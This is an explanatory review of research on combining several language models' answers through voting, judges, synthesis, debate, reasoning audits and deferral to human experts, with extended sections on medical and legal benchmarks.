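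Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the model on 42 open-ended tasks in seven categories, including coding, ethics, fiction and summarising. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2) compared each system's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. These judges had also selected the output in three of the five set-ups, so the researchers repeated the evaluation with independent judges.

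| Team | Final step | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 81% | 61% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges select | 93% | 73% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges select | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Team members vote for the best candidate | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet synthesises | 18% | 31% |

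The order of the results mostly stayed the same, but the first team's lead over a single Opus answer shrank from 31 points to 11. DeepSeek, the only original judge whose developer had no model on any team, gave the three copies of Opus a 62% win rate, slightly above the diverse team's 60%. The experiment also didn't test GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone, so if the judges preferred GPT-5.4's answers to Opus's, always using GPT-5.4 might have done as well as the panel.

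Selection beat synthesis on all 42 tasks, and the gap was by far the largest in the study. However, Sonnet, which is in a less capable tier than Opus, wrote every synthesised answer, so the comparison partly measures Sonnet's writing against that of stronger models. In the table, "vote" means that each team member picked the candidate it thought best, not that identical answers were counted.

Surprisingly, the team with Haiku, a weaker and cheaper model, did better than the team with GPT-5.4. This comparison was unplanned. Swapping the models also changed how many of the team's models came from the same developer, so the cause is unclear.

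### Mixture-of-agents against Self-MoA

Two earlier papers disagree about whether to mix models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a synthesiser did better with answers from six different models than with six answers from one. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite and named their single-model version Self-MoA.

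Both papers used Qwen1.5-110B as the synthesiser and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 grader compares each response with one from GPT-4. Comparing their win rates directly resolves most of the conflict between the papers.

| Source of the six candidates | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six different models | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen1.5-110B only | 56.7% | not reported |
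| WizardLM-2 8x22B only | 63.8% | 65.7% |

The 2024 paper bases its argument for diversity on the 56.7% figure, which matches its separate result when Qwen1.5-110B supplied all the candidates. But WizardLM was the best of the six models, and the same paper's figures already show samples from it beating the mixture. So in both papers, a mixture beats repeated samples from a middling model but loses to repeated samples from the best one.

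Maryanskyy and colleagues offer a different reconciliation as a hypothesis. They suggest that Self-MoA won because synthesis selects poorly, and that the original mixture-of-agents made up for this with several rounds. The table doesn't support that, since the comparisons within the 2024 paper used the same single synthesis step. Their model also treats synthesis as no better than picking a candidate at random, but synthesis took the mixture to 59%, when the six models averaged 37% alone and the best scored 53%. Synthesis also raised WizardLM's own samples from 53% to 66%, although the model assumes that copies add nothing.

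Li and colleagues then used tests with right answers, with one general model, one specialised in mathematics and one in code. On each test, six samples from the appropriate specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried, but this requires knowing which specialist to use. When they averaged the three tests, as if the system didn't know which kind of question it had received, the best mixture scored 60.0% and repeated samples from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Sending each question to the right specialist scored 62.7%, so good routing raised the score much more than mixing did.

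Mixing models doesn't always help, even when they are similarly accurate. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B both scored about 66% alone. Combining six Llama samples gave 71.3%, three from each model gave 70.7%, and six Qwen samples gave 69.0%. Across about 70 sets of candidates per test, higher average accuracy and greater diversity both improved the result, but accuracy mattered more on all three tests.

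It is also unclear from the papers whether selecting one answer or synthesising several works better. In the 2024 experiments, synthesis clearly beat having the same model pick one candidate, the reverse of the result on the 42 tasks. In both tests, answers score higher if another model prefers them. A well-written synthesis can merge useful details from several responses to an open-ended request, but multiple-choice answers contain no such details to merge.

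### Checking where the reasoning diverges

Yang and colleagues built a system, AgentAuditor, for cases where the right answer is present but outvoted. It works on the peers' written reasoning.

1. The system splits each solution into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, which turns the solutions into a tree with a fork wherever they diverge.
3. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch by checking the arithmetic, the logic and any added assumptions.
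4. The system follows the chosen branches to a final answer. It can keep more than one branch open in case an early choice was wrong.

Without further training, an auditor may favour the branch that more models took. The researchers therefore trained theirs on pairs of branches from questions with known answers. They balanced the pairs so that the auditor couldn't use popularity to tell which branch was right.

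AgentAuditor beat a plain vote among small open models from 2024 by an average of 3.2 points across four multi-agent designs and four benchmarks. The gain was smaller when the vote left fewer errors to fix. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, whose votes were already right about 93% of the time.

The most informative test used TriviaQA, with three candidate answers for each of about 3,000 questions. The vote got roughly 1,200 questions wrong. For 76% of those, no candidate was right, so choosing better among the candidates could have corrected about 287. The paper reports each method's accuracy and the share of these errors it recovered, which together imply roughly the following counts.

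| Method | Wrong votes corrected, of 287 | Right votes spoiled, of 1,796 | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge that reads whole solutions | 152 | 192 | −40 |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 105 | 73 | +32 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 137 | 32 | +105 |

The ordinary judge chose correct minority answers most often, but it still did worse than a vote because it overturned correct majority answers even more often. Training mainly taught the auditor when to keep the majority answer. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the trained auditor scored 4.4 points higher than the vote, and the untrained auditor scored 2.5 points higher.

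The paper's main test of recovering outvoted right answers is less reliable. The paper reports that AgentAuditor recovered 82% of them on AMC, a mathematics competition, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 11 or 12 questions. The ordinary judge recovered 73% on AMC and 7% on GSM8K, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

Auditing used 973 tokens per question, a judge that read every solution in full used 1,762, and a vote uses none. The trained version of auditing also needs labelled questions. Auditing requires solutions with visible steps, so it couldn't work on the bare answer letters that CURE's peers pass on.

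### What debate adds to a vote

A debate normally still ends with a vote, so the useful comparison is between the votes before and after the debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared them in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. They tried three communication patterns, each with two, three and five rounds. The debate row shows the version with the best average, which slightly favors debate.

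| | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
| Vote before debate | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

With Qwen, voting's whole lead over debate came from one set of arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and the best debate scored 84%. The two methods were about equal on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, voting stayed ahead even without the arithmetic problems.

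Choi and colleagues explain the lack of progress with a mathematical model in which each agent treats its peers' answers as extra votes. Suppose an agent's belief is like an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then adds one ball for each of five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of those answers are right, so six of the ten balls are now for the right answer, which is still 60%. The share may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its expected value stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale.

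The proof assumes that agents count answers without checking them, so it can't show that checking is useless. To measure how much a bias towards the truth could help, the researchers used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. Two versions that needed no answer key nudged agents towards the majority instead. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the average accuracy of a plain vote.

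Several papers from 2026 respond by looking for that bias. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with an earlier proof that debate can beat voting if a right answer is present at the start and other conditions hold. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can bias a model's private critique of the debate toward the right answer.

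Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, propose two changes to debate. The first is to sample extra answers and start the debate with as many different ones as possible. The second is to train the agents to state calibrated confidence and to take account of one another's. They report beating both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Choosing different answers discards the counts that a vote relies on, since an answer that appeared six times may enter the debate only once. A fair baseline would therefore be a vote over all the answers sampled.

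The most direct measurement of what interaction adds comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, published in October. They divide the gain over the initial vote into three parts:

gain = outvoted right answers recovered + right answers that nobody gave at first − right votes spoiled

One study used groups of four agents, mostly slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B or OLMo-3-7B. To separate the effect of debate from that of the final step, it applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, before the debate and after each round. Accuracy was 76.1% for the initial vote, 76.5% for the final step without debate, and 78.5% for the final step after three rounds of debate. Debate therefore added about 2 percentage points in this test and required four times as many answers.

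When voting used 20 samples to match debate's compute, ordinary debate still scored higher with Qwen3-4B, averaging 74.8% over eight tests against 71.6% for voting. Most of that lead came from a set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points on average but lost by 3 on MATH-500.

Agents in these experiments responded to the content of an argument. Zhao and colleagues showed a model right and wrong explanations of equal length, with the answers removed. The right ones moved it further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and dataset. The agents therefore did more than count answers, although this doesn't mean they judge arguments well enough to beat a vote every time.

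Debate also eliminates some correct answers. In one group of Qwen3-4B agents, the vote's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.3% over five rounds, but the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. A perfect judge choosing among the first answers would have scored almost 8 points higher than the final vote.

### Which rule fits which panel

A plain vote works well when the answers are short and a program can compare them, and when the models are similarly accurate and usually right. It needs no model calls beyond those that produce the candidate answers, so any other rule should outperform it to justify being used. Weighting the votes makes sense if labelled questions show that different models are better at different subjects. If one model is best at everything, sampling it repeatedly is likely to produce better candidates than asking several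 models.

A judge is worth adding when correct answers are often in the minority, or when the answers are free text that can't be counted. It must also be good at preserving correct majorities, which the untrained judge on TriviaQA was not. Auditing the forks is a better option when the peers show their steps and there are enough labelled questions to train the auditor. Synthesis suits long answers with parts worth merging, if the synthesiser is at least as capable as the models whose answers it reads. Of these rules for combining a fixed set of candidates, only synthesis can produce a correct answer when every candidate is wrong, but on mathematics problems a fresh attempt without the candidates did better in such cases.

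Debate needs a budget for several rounds and agents that can recognise a better argument. It is easiest to justify when the first answers disagree and a judge can't settle the question from those answers alone.

A gate removes many of the easy questions, so a designer should compare the rules on escalated questions with known answers, not on the whole benchmark. Every rule except debate can run on the same saved candidates, so comparing those rules takes only one set of calls to the peers.

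## Does consulting several models reduce errors in medicine and law?

In most medical and legal tests, a panel of models makes fewer errors than its average member, but it beats its best member much less often. The comparison with the best member matters more in practice, because a hospital or law firm can usually identify that model by testing each one on a few hundred questions with known answers, and then use it alone. Unlike CURE and ConfAgents, most of the panels in these tests have no gate, so every model answers every question. Their results show how much a panel can help, but not whether a gate could identify the questions where it would help.

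### Votes on exam questions

A panel of models can look much more useful when compared with its average model than with its best one. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* reports a test of five models on 203 questions, with five attempts per model. The models averaged 78.1%, and the best, OpenAI's o1, scored 84.0%. The most common of the 25 answers to each question was right 84.2% of the time, which is 6 points better than the average model but less than one question better than o1.

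In law, a majority vote did clearly worse than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. Scores ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of 74.6%. A majority vote scored 84.3%, with 19 fewer right answers than Gemini alone.

The right answer was nearly always somewhere in the panel. At least one model gave it on 98.4% of the questions, and the five that defeated every model were mostly unfair or unclear. One needed a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous and one turned on a contested doctrine. Gemini missed 29 questions, and some other model got 24 of those right. But the vote couldn't pick those answers out, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.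 (That figure may overstate the problem if it includes questions that only one model missed, where the share is 100% by definition.)

Weak members probably hurt the vote too. Six of the 15 models scored below 71%, and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The study doesn't report a vote among only the four best models, which scored between 85.6% and 90.5%. Such a vote might do better, although those four also gave the most similar answers. Choosing a model by subject, as EMRC does in medicine, would have had little room to improve accuracy, because the stronger models led in nearly every area of law.

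A panel of models can outperform its best member and still be a poor choice. In *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team behind AgentAuditor) combined four 13-billion-parameter models into a system called LLM-Synergy. One version learns a single voting weight for each model. The other groups questions by text similarity and learns separate weights for each group.

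On MedMCQA, the best of the four models scored 32.0%, the weighted vote scored 35.8%, and the version with separate weights scored 38.0%. With 4,183 test questions, a gain of 6 points is well beyond chance. On MedQA, the weighted vote scored 37.26%, the same as the best model, which suggests that that model's weight decided nearly every vote. Separate weights added 0.9 points, or 11 questions out of 1,272.

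However, the team also tested GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions, where it scored 71% on MedMCQA and 66.5% on MedQA, but left it out of the ensemble. Anyone with access to GPT-4 would have made far fewer errors by using it alone. The sample scores may be unreliable, though, because MedAlpaca, one of the small models, scored 70% on the MedQA sample and only 37% on the full test, and the paper doesn't explain why.

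LLM-Synergy's 96.4% on PubMedQA needs the same caution as CURE's 95.0%, because most of its 11,269 test questions must come from the automatically labelled set. Two of its four models scored 93.1% and 93.2%, about what a model would score by always answering "yes".

The best result for a plain vote comes from radiology. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice questions that described images in words (*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*). The majority was right on 153 questions, and the best single model, DeepSeek-R1, was right on 148. These counts may be off by a few questions, because some of the paper's figures contradict each other. For one question, the paper reports that 19 of the 34 models were right, but also that the most common answer was wrong and received 12% of the votes.

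| Test | Questions | Average member | Best member | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gastroenterology, five models | 203 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 305 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| LLM-Synergy on MedMCQA, four models | 4,183 | 29.3% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| LLM-Synergy on MedQA, four models | 1,272 | 27.4% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Radiology, 34 models | 169 | 74.3% | 87.6% | 90.5% |

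The law and radiology panels had almost the same average accuracy, but the radiology vote scored 6 points higher than the law vote. Wrong answers were probably more scattered in radiology. When the radiology majority was wrong, it typically had only 56% of the votes, compared with 88% when it was right. The best law model was also further ahead of the others, so the law vote had to improve more on the panel's average accuracy to match it.

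### Copies of one model

Some medical "councils" consist of several copies of the same model. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested five copies of GPT-4 on 325 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. If all five agreed, the system returned their answer. If not, another copy summarised their arguments and asked a question about the point in dispute, and all five answered again. This repeated until they agreed.

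This is a gated system in which agreement is the gate. The five copies agreed at once on 260 questions, or 80%, and seven of those answers were wrong, a selective risk of 2.7%. On the other 65 questions, discussion turned ten wrong majorities into right answers and two right majorities into wrong ones. Accuracy on them rose from 71% to 83%. Over the whole exam, the council scored 94.7%, compared with 91.7% for a vote on the first answers. (The paper's tables don't quite match, and the gain is either eight or ten questions.)

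On ten questions, no copy started with a right answer, and the council never reached one. Discussion was therefore a way to choose among the first answers and didn't produce new ones. It took between two and four rounds on average, so a disputed question needed ten to twenty answers plus the summaries. Shaikh and colleagues didn't compare this with a vote over the same number of independent answers, which would show whether the discussion was worthwhile.

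Asking the same question several times and taking a vote doesn't help every model. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, researchers asked four models about 94 cases with images, up to 20 times each. Voting over ten answers raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 46 correct cases to 52. Gemini 3 Pro got 70 right on its first answer and 68 with 20 answers, a difference well within chance. GPT-5 and GPT-4o did not change significantly either. Switching from Claude to Gemini improved accuracy far more than sampling Claude 20 times.

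### Diagnosing open cases

Doctors diagnose real patients without four options to choose from. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined free-text diagnoses from five models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B). Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses for each of 2,133 written cases. The researchers matched each diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms, so that "chlamydia infection" and "chlamydial infection" counted as the same answer. A diagnosis in position *r* on a list earned 1/*r* points, multiplied by a weight for that model's accuracy on other cases.

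Suppose three equally weighted models each rank a different diagnosis first, but all rank pulmonary embolism second. Pulmonary embolism scores 3 × ½ = 1.5 points and the others score 1 each, so it comes first in the combined list.

The combined list contained the right diagnosis more often than any single model's list did, and this held in each of the five most common specialties. But its top diagnosis was right only about as often as the best model's first choice. A diagnosis that only one or two models gave can still make a list of five, but it has to outrank all the others to come first. So this kind of panel is more useful for suggesting possibilities to a doctor than for making the diagnosis.

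Adding physicians helped more reliably than adding models. Zöller and colleagues had 40,762 physician diagnoses for the same cases. Adding even one physician's list improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Two models also tended to make the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, and the researchers expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

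*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) provides stronger evidence for mixing models. It compares a mixed team with teams of copies of one model that worked in the same way, so extra calls are unlikely to explain the difference. On one set of rare-disease cases, the mixed team's first diagnosis was right 40% of the time, compared with 35% for the best team of copies (all Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 30% for the best single model (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The mixed team also did best on another set of 88 cases, for which a doctor checked the results. Teams of copies did not always beat the same model working alone.

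*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent councils on eye disease. In February and March 2026, the researchers gave 100 written cases to three councils of four models each. Each model wrote a diagnosis, four alternatives and a five-item plan. All four then reviewed and ranked the anonymous answers, and a chair model used the answers and reviews to write a final version in the same format. The flagship council was Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

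| Council | Right diagnosis, average member | Right diagnosis, council | Potentially harmful, average member | Potentially harmful, council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship models | 90.8% | 95% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Faster, cheaper models | 86.5% | 96% | 31.8% | 16% |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91% | 38.5% | 22% |

These gains are measured against the average member. With 100 cases, each case is one percentage point, so a flagship model that got three or four more cases right than the average would have nearly matched its council. Each council also made nine model calls per case, and the study did not test a single model with a similar number of calls, such as one that writes four answers, reviews them and merges them.

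The drop in potential harm is larger and harder to dismiss. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged each answer against notes written by eye specialists, using a rubric that treated every wrong diagnosis as harmful. If it followed the rubric, the flagship models gave harmful answers despite a correct diagnosis in about 13% of cases, and their council did so in 5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better advice after a correct diagnosis. A chair that reads four plans can pick the best five of up to 20 steps, and multiple-choice questions can't measure the benefit of combining answers this way.

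Panels have also worked on real hospital documents. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* reports a test in which models read letters about liver-surgery patients and graded their complications on the Clavien-Dindo scale, which ranks complications by the treatment they required. A majority vote of all the models gave the right grade 79.4% of the time, more often than any single model. Without the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the vote scored 78.6%. On a simpler two-grade task, both votes scored 94.8%, about level with the best commercial models. However, the models were classifying records after treatment, and an error there is less dangerous than an error in choosing the treatment.

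### When every model reads the same reference

Looking up a trusted source is an alternative to asking more models, and a system can do both. In the second half of the radiology experiment, GPT-4o mini searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, for evidence on each answer option and wrote a neutral report. All 34 models were given the same report and answered again.

| | Without the report | With the report |
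| --- | --- | --- |
| Average model | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Best single model | 87.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | 91.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Majority vote | 90.5% | 88.2% |
| Typical share of models giving the most common answer | 85% | 97% |

The report made the average model 7 points more accurate, but the vote of all 34 models did not improve. The vote seems to have got four fewer questions right, although the paper's figures contradict each other, so such a small change is uncertain. Small models gained the most. Gemma 3 4B went from 86 right answers to 121, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 148 to 142. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, when given the report, did at least as well as the vote, whether or not the voting models had the report.

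A shared source can also spread an error. Agreement grew around a right answer on 95 questions and around a wrong one on 11. On one question, the number of models with the right answer fell from 15 to 6 after they read the report. Farajiamiri and colleagues found that at least 80% of the models chose the same wrong option on one question without the report and on three with it. A gate that accepted any answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted all of these wrong answers.

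In one of these cases, a biopsy had shown that a patient's lung lesion was a cancer from the digestive tract, and a scan showed a second lesion elsewhere. Most models treated the biopsy result as evidence about the second lesion and answered that the cancer had spread to the chest wall. The recorded answer was encapsulated fat necrosis, which is harmless.

In another case, a patient with bone cancer had a sudden fall in blood pressure after surgery, and a scan showed blockages in the arteries of both lungs. The models chose blood clots, the most common cause, but the recorded answer was fragments of tumour. The two could not be told apart from the written description, so the question may be as much at fault as the models. Doctors could easily make the same guess from the same text. Neither error came from a false statement in the report, and the first also occurred without the report.

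Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest letting models retrieve different evidence, so that one misleading report can't influence all of them. They did not test this.

### Written answers and citations in law

The Colombian benchmark also shows that a high multiple-choice score does not reliably predict good written answers, which are what a lawyer would read. Besides the 305 closed questions, it has 737 that call for written answers. Two judge models scored these answers from 0 to 1 against experts' answers. No model averaged above 0.45, including those that scored 86% to 91% on the closed questions.

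The score mostly measures how many facts an answer shares with the reference, and longer answers tend to score higher, so it doesn't show that more than half of the answers were wrong. When a legal team checked a sample graded by a separate, stricter judge model, they considered 42% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the judge accepted only 9%. The models' ranking was much more stable, and was nearly the same for written answers as for multiple choice. An exam can therefore help someone choose a model, but it can't show whether the model's written advice is safe to use.

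Citations were a particular weakness. In 350 of the written questions, the models cited 5,140 numbered laws or rulings, and 53% of these citations were right. Another 45% were to real laws or rulings that did not support the claim, and just under 2% were to ones that did not exist. Checking that the cited law or ruling exists would therefore catch very few of the errors. GPT-5.4 got 90% of its citations right, while Nemotron 49B got only 23% right.

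Manrique and colleagues did not test a panel of models on the written questions. A panel would have to compare whole arguments as well as citations, and models could agree on a conclusion but disagree about the law behind it. The hardest questions were about exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent statute applied. Other models without access to the text are unlikely to know these either, so looking up the law seems a better remedy than a vote. However, earlier research that the team cites found that commercial legal tools that search for sources still had error rates of 17% to 33%.

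### Counting harm instead of errors

A panel that makes fewer errors overall could still make more of the dangerous ones. Few studies measure this, and their results need careful interpretation. In the radiology study, three doctors rated the likely consequences of wrong answers, and 72% of the answers fell into the moderate or high categories. These answers are reported as 572 incorrect model outputs, but the question sets contain exactly 572 wrong options, so the ratings describe possible errors, not how often models made them. The doctors' ratings also agreed barely more than chance would predict.

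The NOHARM benchmark measures harm more directly, using real requests from doctors for a specialist's advice. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases. In an updated version that includes models from 2026, following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

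General-purpose models did better on this benchmark when several worked together, but four commercial clinical tools that look up medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error. As in radiology, retrieval is a serious alternative to a panel of models.

The fact that most errors are omissions also affects how a panel should combine its models' advice. Voting on each recommendation removes unusual suggestions, which protects against dangerous advice but can also remove a necessary test that only one model suggested. Merging the models' lists keeps that test but can also let dangerous advice through.

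Voting is much better suited to filtering out harmful suggestions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models input from simulated clinicians that contained harmful next steps, and measured how many of these steps the models repeated. It then took several samples from each model and kept only the recommendations that appeared in most of that model's samples.

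| Worst likely outcome of the harmful step | Repeated before filtering | Repeated after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild harm | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate harm | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe harm | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The filter worked best on the most dangerous advice and kept most of the beneficial recommendations. For 10 of the 21 models, it would have removed every potentially fatal step. In each case, all the samples came from the same model, so a panel of different models would need to improve on these figures to justify its cost.

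### What carries over to practice

Models are less likely to have seen the questions during training in some of these studies than in others. The eye cases became public after the training cut-offs of the models tested, and the licensing questions that the council answered came out nine months after GPT-4's training data ended. But 80 of the 169 radiology questions came from a public collection of cases. Models that have seen a question are more likely to agree on the right answer, which would make their agreement look more trustworthy than it is for a new patient.

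The age of the models also affects how much a panel can help. The models in LLM-Synergy and in the study with physicians date from 2023 and early 2024, and they made many errors for a panel to correct. GPT-6 Sol made only one error on the rheumatology exam, which left almost no room for improvement. Difficult open cases are now a better place to look for a benefit, and the rare-disease and eye studies suggest there may be one.

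The people who use the advice can also introduce errors. As part of the NOHARM study, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each case. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 or any tool they liked did better than those without AI. But they often left out valuable recommendations that the model had made, and they still scored below the leading models working alone. Wu and colleagues calculate that physicians' plans with those recommendations added would have outscored both the physicians and the AI. The same problem would arise if a panel of models found a better answer, because the people using it could still leave out parts of it.

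That experiment used written cases and mostly a single chat model. None of these medical and legal studies tested a gated panel with doctors, patients or lawyers using it for real decisions, so it is unknown whether users would check an answer less carefully after learning that several models agreed on it. Less checking would be most dangerous on questions that all the models get wrong.

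## When should the question go to a person instead?

In the earlier worked example, the panel got 85 of its 250 escalated questions (34%) wrong, partly because the first gate had sent it the hard ones. A high-stakes system therefore needs a second gate after the panel that either returns the panel's answer or defers the question to a person.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a system with both gates. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over if confidence is low, and an expert gets the question if the system is still too uncertain. They measure the total cost as

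P(wrong answer returned) + *λ*_c × average computing cost + *λ*_a × P(question deferred)

Under Chow's rule, a *λ*_a of 0.1 means deferring any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In simulations with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on three of four question sets. It had no clear advantage on the fourth, MedQA, probably because the confidence estimates were poor there.

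Letting models try a second time can reduce the number of questions that reach a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that a system for grading answers could handle more cases, with the same guarantee on errors, if it evaluated the uncertain ones again before abstaining.

### Reading a risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how much a system gains by deferring. It plots the error rate among the answers the system keeps (the selective risk) against the share it keeps (the coverage), as it defers answers starting with the least certain. At the right-hand end, the system answers everything, so the height of the curve is the ordinary error rate. As coverage drops, the curve falls quickly if the confidence signal is good, but stays flat if the signal is useless, because the deferred questions are then no harder than the rest.

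A hospital whose doctors can review a fifth of the questions can use the curve of error rate against coverage to find the system's error rate on the other 80%. If the hospital starts from an error rate it can tolerate, it can use the same curve to find what share of questions the system can answer.

### Consultation makes agreement less informative

The obvious signal for the second gate is how many panel members agree. In November, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested whether it still works after the members have consulted one another. Their protocol takes nine calls per question:

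1. The model names three relevant medical specialties (one call).
2. Three agents, each in the role of one specialist, analyse the question separately and vote (three calls).
3. A coordinator summarises the analyses in a report of three to five sentences (one call).
4. Each agent reads the report and the start of its own analysis, then votes again (three calls).
5. A final call reads the revised positions and picks the answer (one call).

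The same model plays every role. The researchers ran the protocol with three open models on 1,272 MedQA questions and on 2,000 questions from VM14K, a Vietnamese medical benchmark. These are the MedQA results:

| | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous votes, before and after consultation | 81%, 97% | 90%, 96% | 56%, 84% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers, before and after | 90%, 85% | 94%, 92% | 80%, 71% |
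| AUROC of agreement, before and after | 69%, 54% | 68%, 57% | 67%, 57% |
| Accuracy of one step-by-step answer | 82.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy of self-consistency, five samples | 86.3% | 91.7% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy of consultation, nine calls | 83.3% | 90.7% | 67.1% |

Consultation made the agents unanimous more often, but their unanimous answers became less accurate. The AUROC for detecting errors from agreement fell close to 50%, the level of random guessing. On the Vietnamese questions, it fell from 62–65% to 54–56%.

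The extra calls did not improve accuracy either. On MedQA, consultation scored 0.9 to 4.4 points below self-consistency and about the same as a single step-by-step answer. On the Vietnamese questions, consultation and self-consistency were equally accurate, but consultation used about twice as many tokens.

The choice of votes matters a lot for a hospital that can review a fifth of the questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on MedQA as counts per 1,000 questions.

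| Basis for deferring 200 questions | Errors among 800 returned answers | Errors among 200 deferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 134 | 33 |
| Votes after consultation | 124 | 43 |
| Votes before consultation | 82 | 85 |

After consultation, 97% of the questions had the same score, three votes out of three. To defer a fifth of all the questions, the system had to pick most of the deferred ones at random from that group.

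The tied group also mixed two kinds of question that ended in the same unanimous vote. If the agents had agreed from the start, the final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. If they had first split two to one, it was right only 58% to 63% of the time.

The signal disappeared because dissenting agents switched to the majority whether they were right or wrong. When exactly one of the three agents initially had the right answer, the final answer was wrong in 65% to 78% of cases across both benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues then simulated a rule under which only wrong dissenters switched. Nearly as many votes ended up unanimous, but the AUROC stayed between 61% and 68%. Agreement would therefore remain informative if the agents changed their minds for good reasons.

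### Deferring on the first votes

Using three different models did not solve the problem. Before consultation, a council of all three models was unanimous on only 40% of the Vietnamese questions, but 86% of those answers were right, compared with 80% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. After consultation, it was unanimous on 79% of the questions and right on 74% of those, and the AUROC fell from 68% to 57%. Most of the new agreement came from Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest member, adopting the others' answers. The council also scored 2.2 points below self-consistency with Qwen3-32B alone. Letting the agents read one another's full analyses instead of the short report didn't prevent the loss of signal either.

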